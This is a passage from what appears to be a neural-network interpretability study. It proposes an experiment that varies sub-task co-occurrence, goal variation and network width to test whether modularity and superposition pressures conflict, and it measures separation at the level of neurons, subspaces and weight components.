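Each study above changes one or two of the relevant conditions and measures the result at one or two levels. Finding out whether the pressures oppose each other would require varying them together on a task whose parts are known. The two-digit task that McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq suggested would be a good basis if it were extended from two sub-tasks to many digit-like ones.

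The experimenters would vary three things independently: how often two sub-tasks occur on the same input, whether the goals stay fixed or keep changing, and how wide the network is compared with the number of features it could usefully store. When the goals change, they should never repeat, as in the original suggestion. The experimenters should run every combination once with ordinary weight decay and once with a penalty on connections or activity. A control with the same inputs but no separable sub-tasks would show how much structure comes from the penalty alone.

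They would then measure separation in the same networks at several levels. They would compute a graph score and remove neurons to test for separate locations, and they would fit subspaces to test for separate directions, using untrained networks as a control for the subspaces. To test for separate mechanisms in the weights, they would try to write each layer's table of weights as a sum of simpler components, like the sum with one term per circuit in Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction, and remove one component at a time. Finally, they would change the goal for one sub-task, retrain on that sub-task alone, and record how fast the network adapts and how much its performance on the other sub-tasks drops. This last test would be the most important because removing a function shows only that it is separate now, and only retraining tests the advantage that premise 1 relies on.

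If a modular environment leads sub-tasks that are rarely used together to share neurons without entangling their mechanisms, then making the sub-tasks coincide less often in a narrow network should lower the scores based on neurons but leave those based on weight components high. Retraining one sub-task should also do little damage when the goals have been changing. If sharing neurons also entangles the mechanisms, the scores should fall at every level and the damage should grow. If the scores based on weight components are equally high with fixed goals, with changing goals and in the version without separable sub-tasks, premise 1 would be doubtful for a reason unrelated to superposition.
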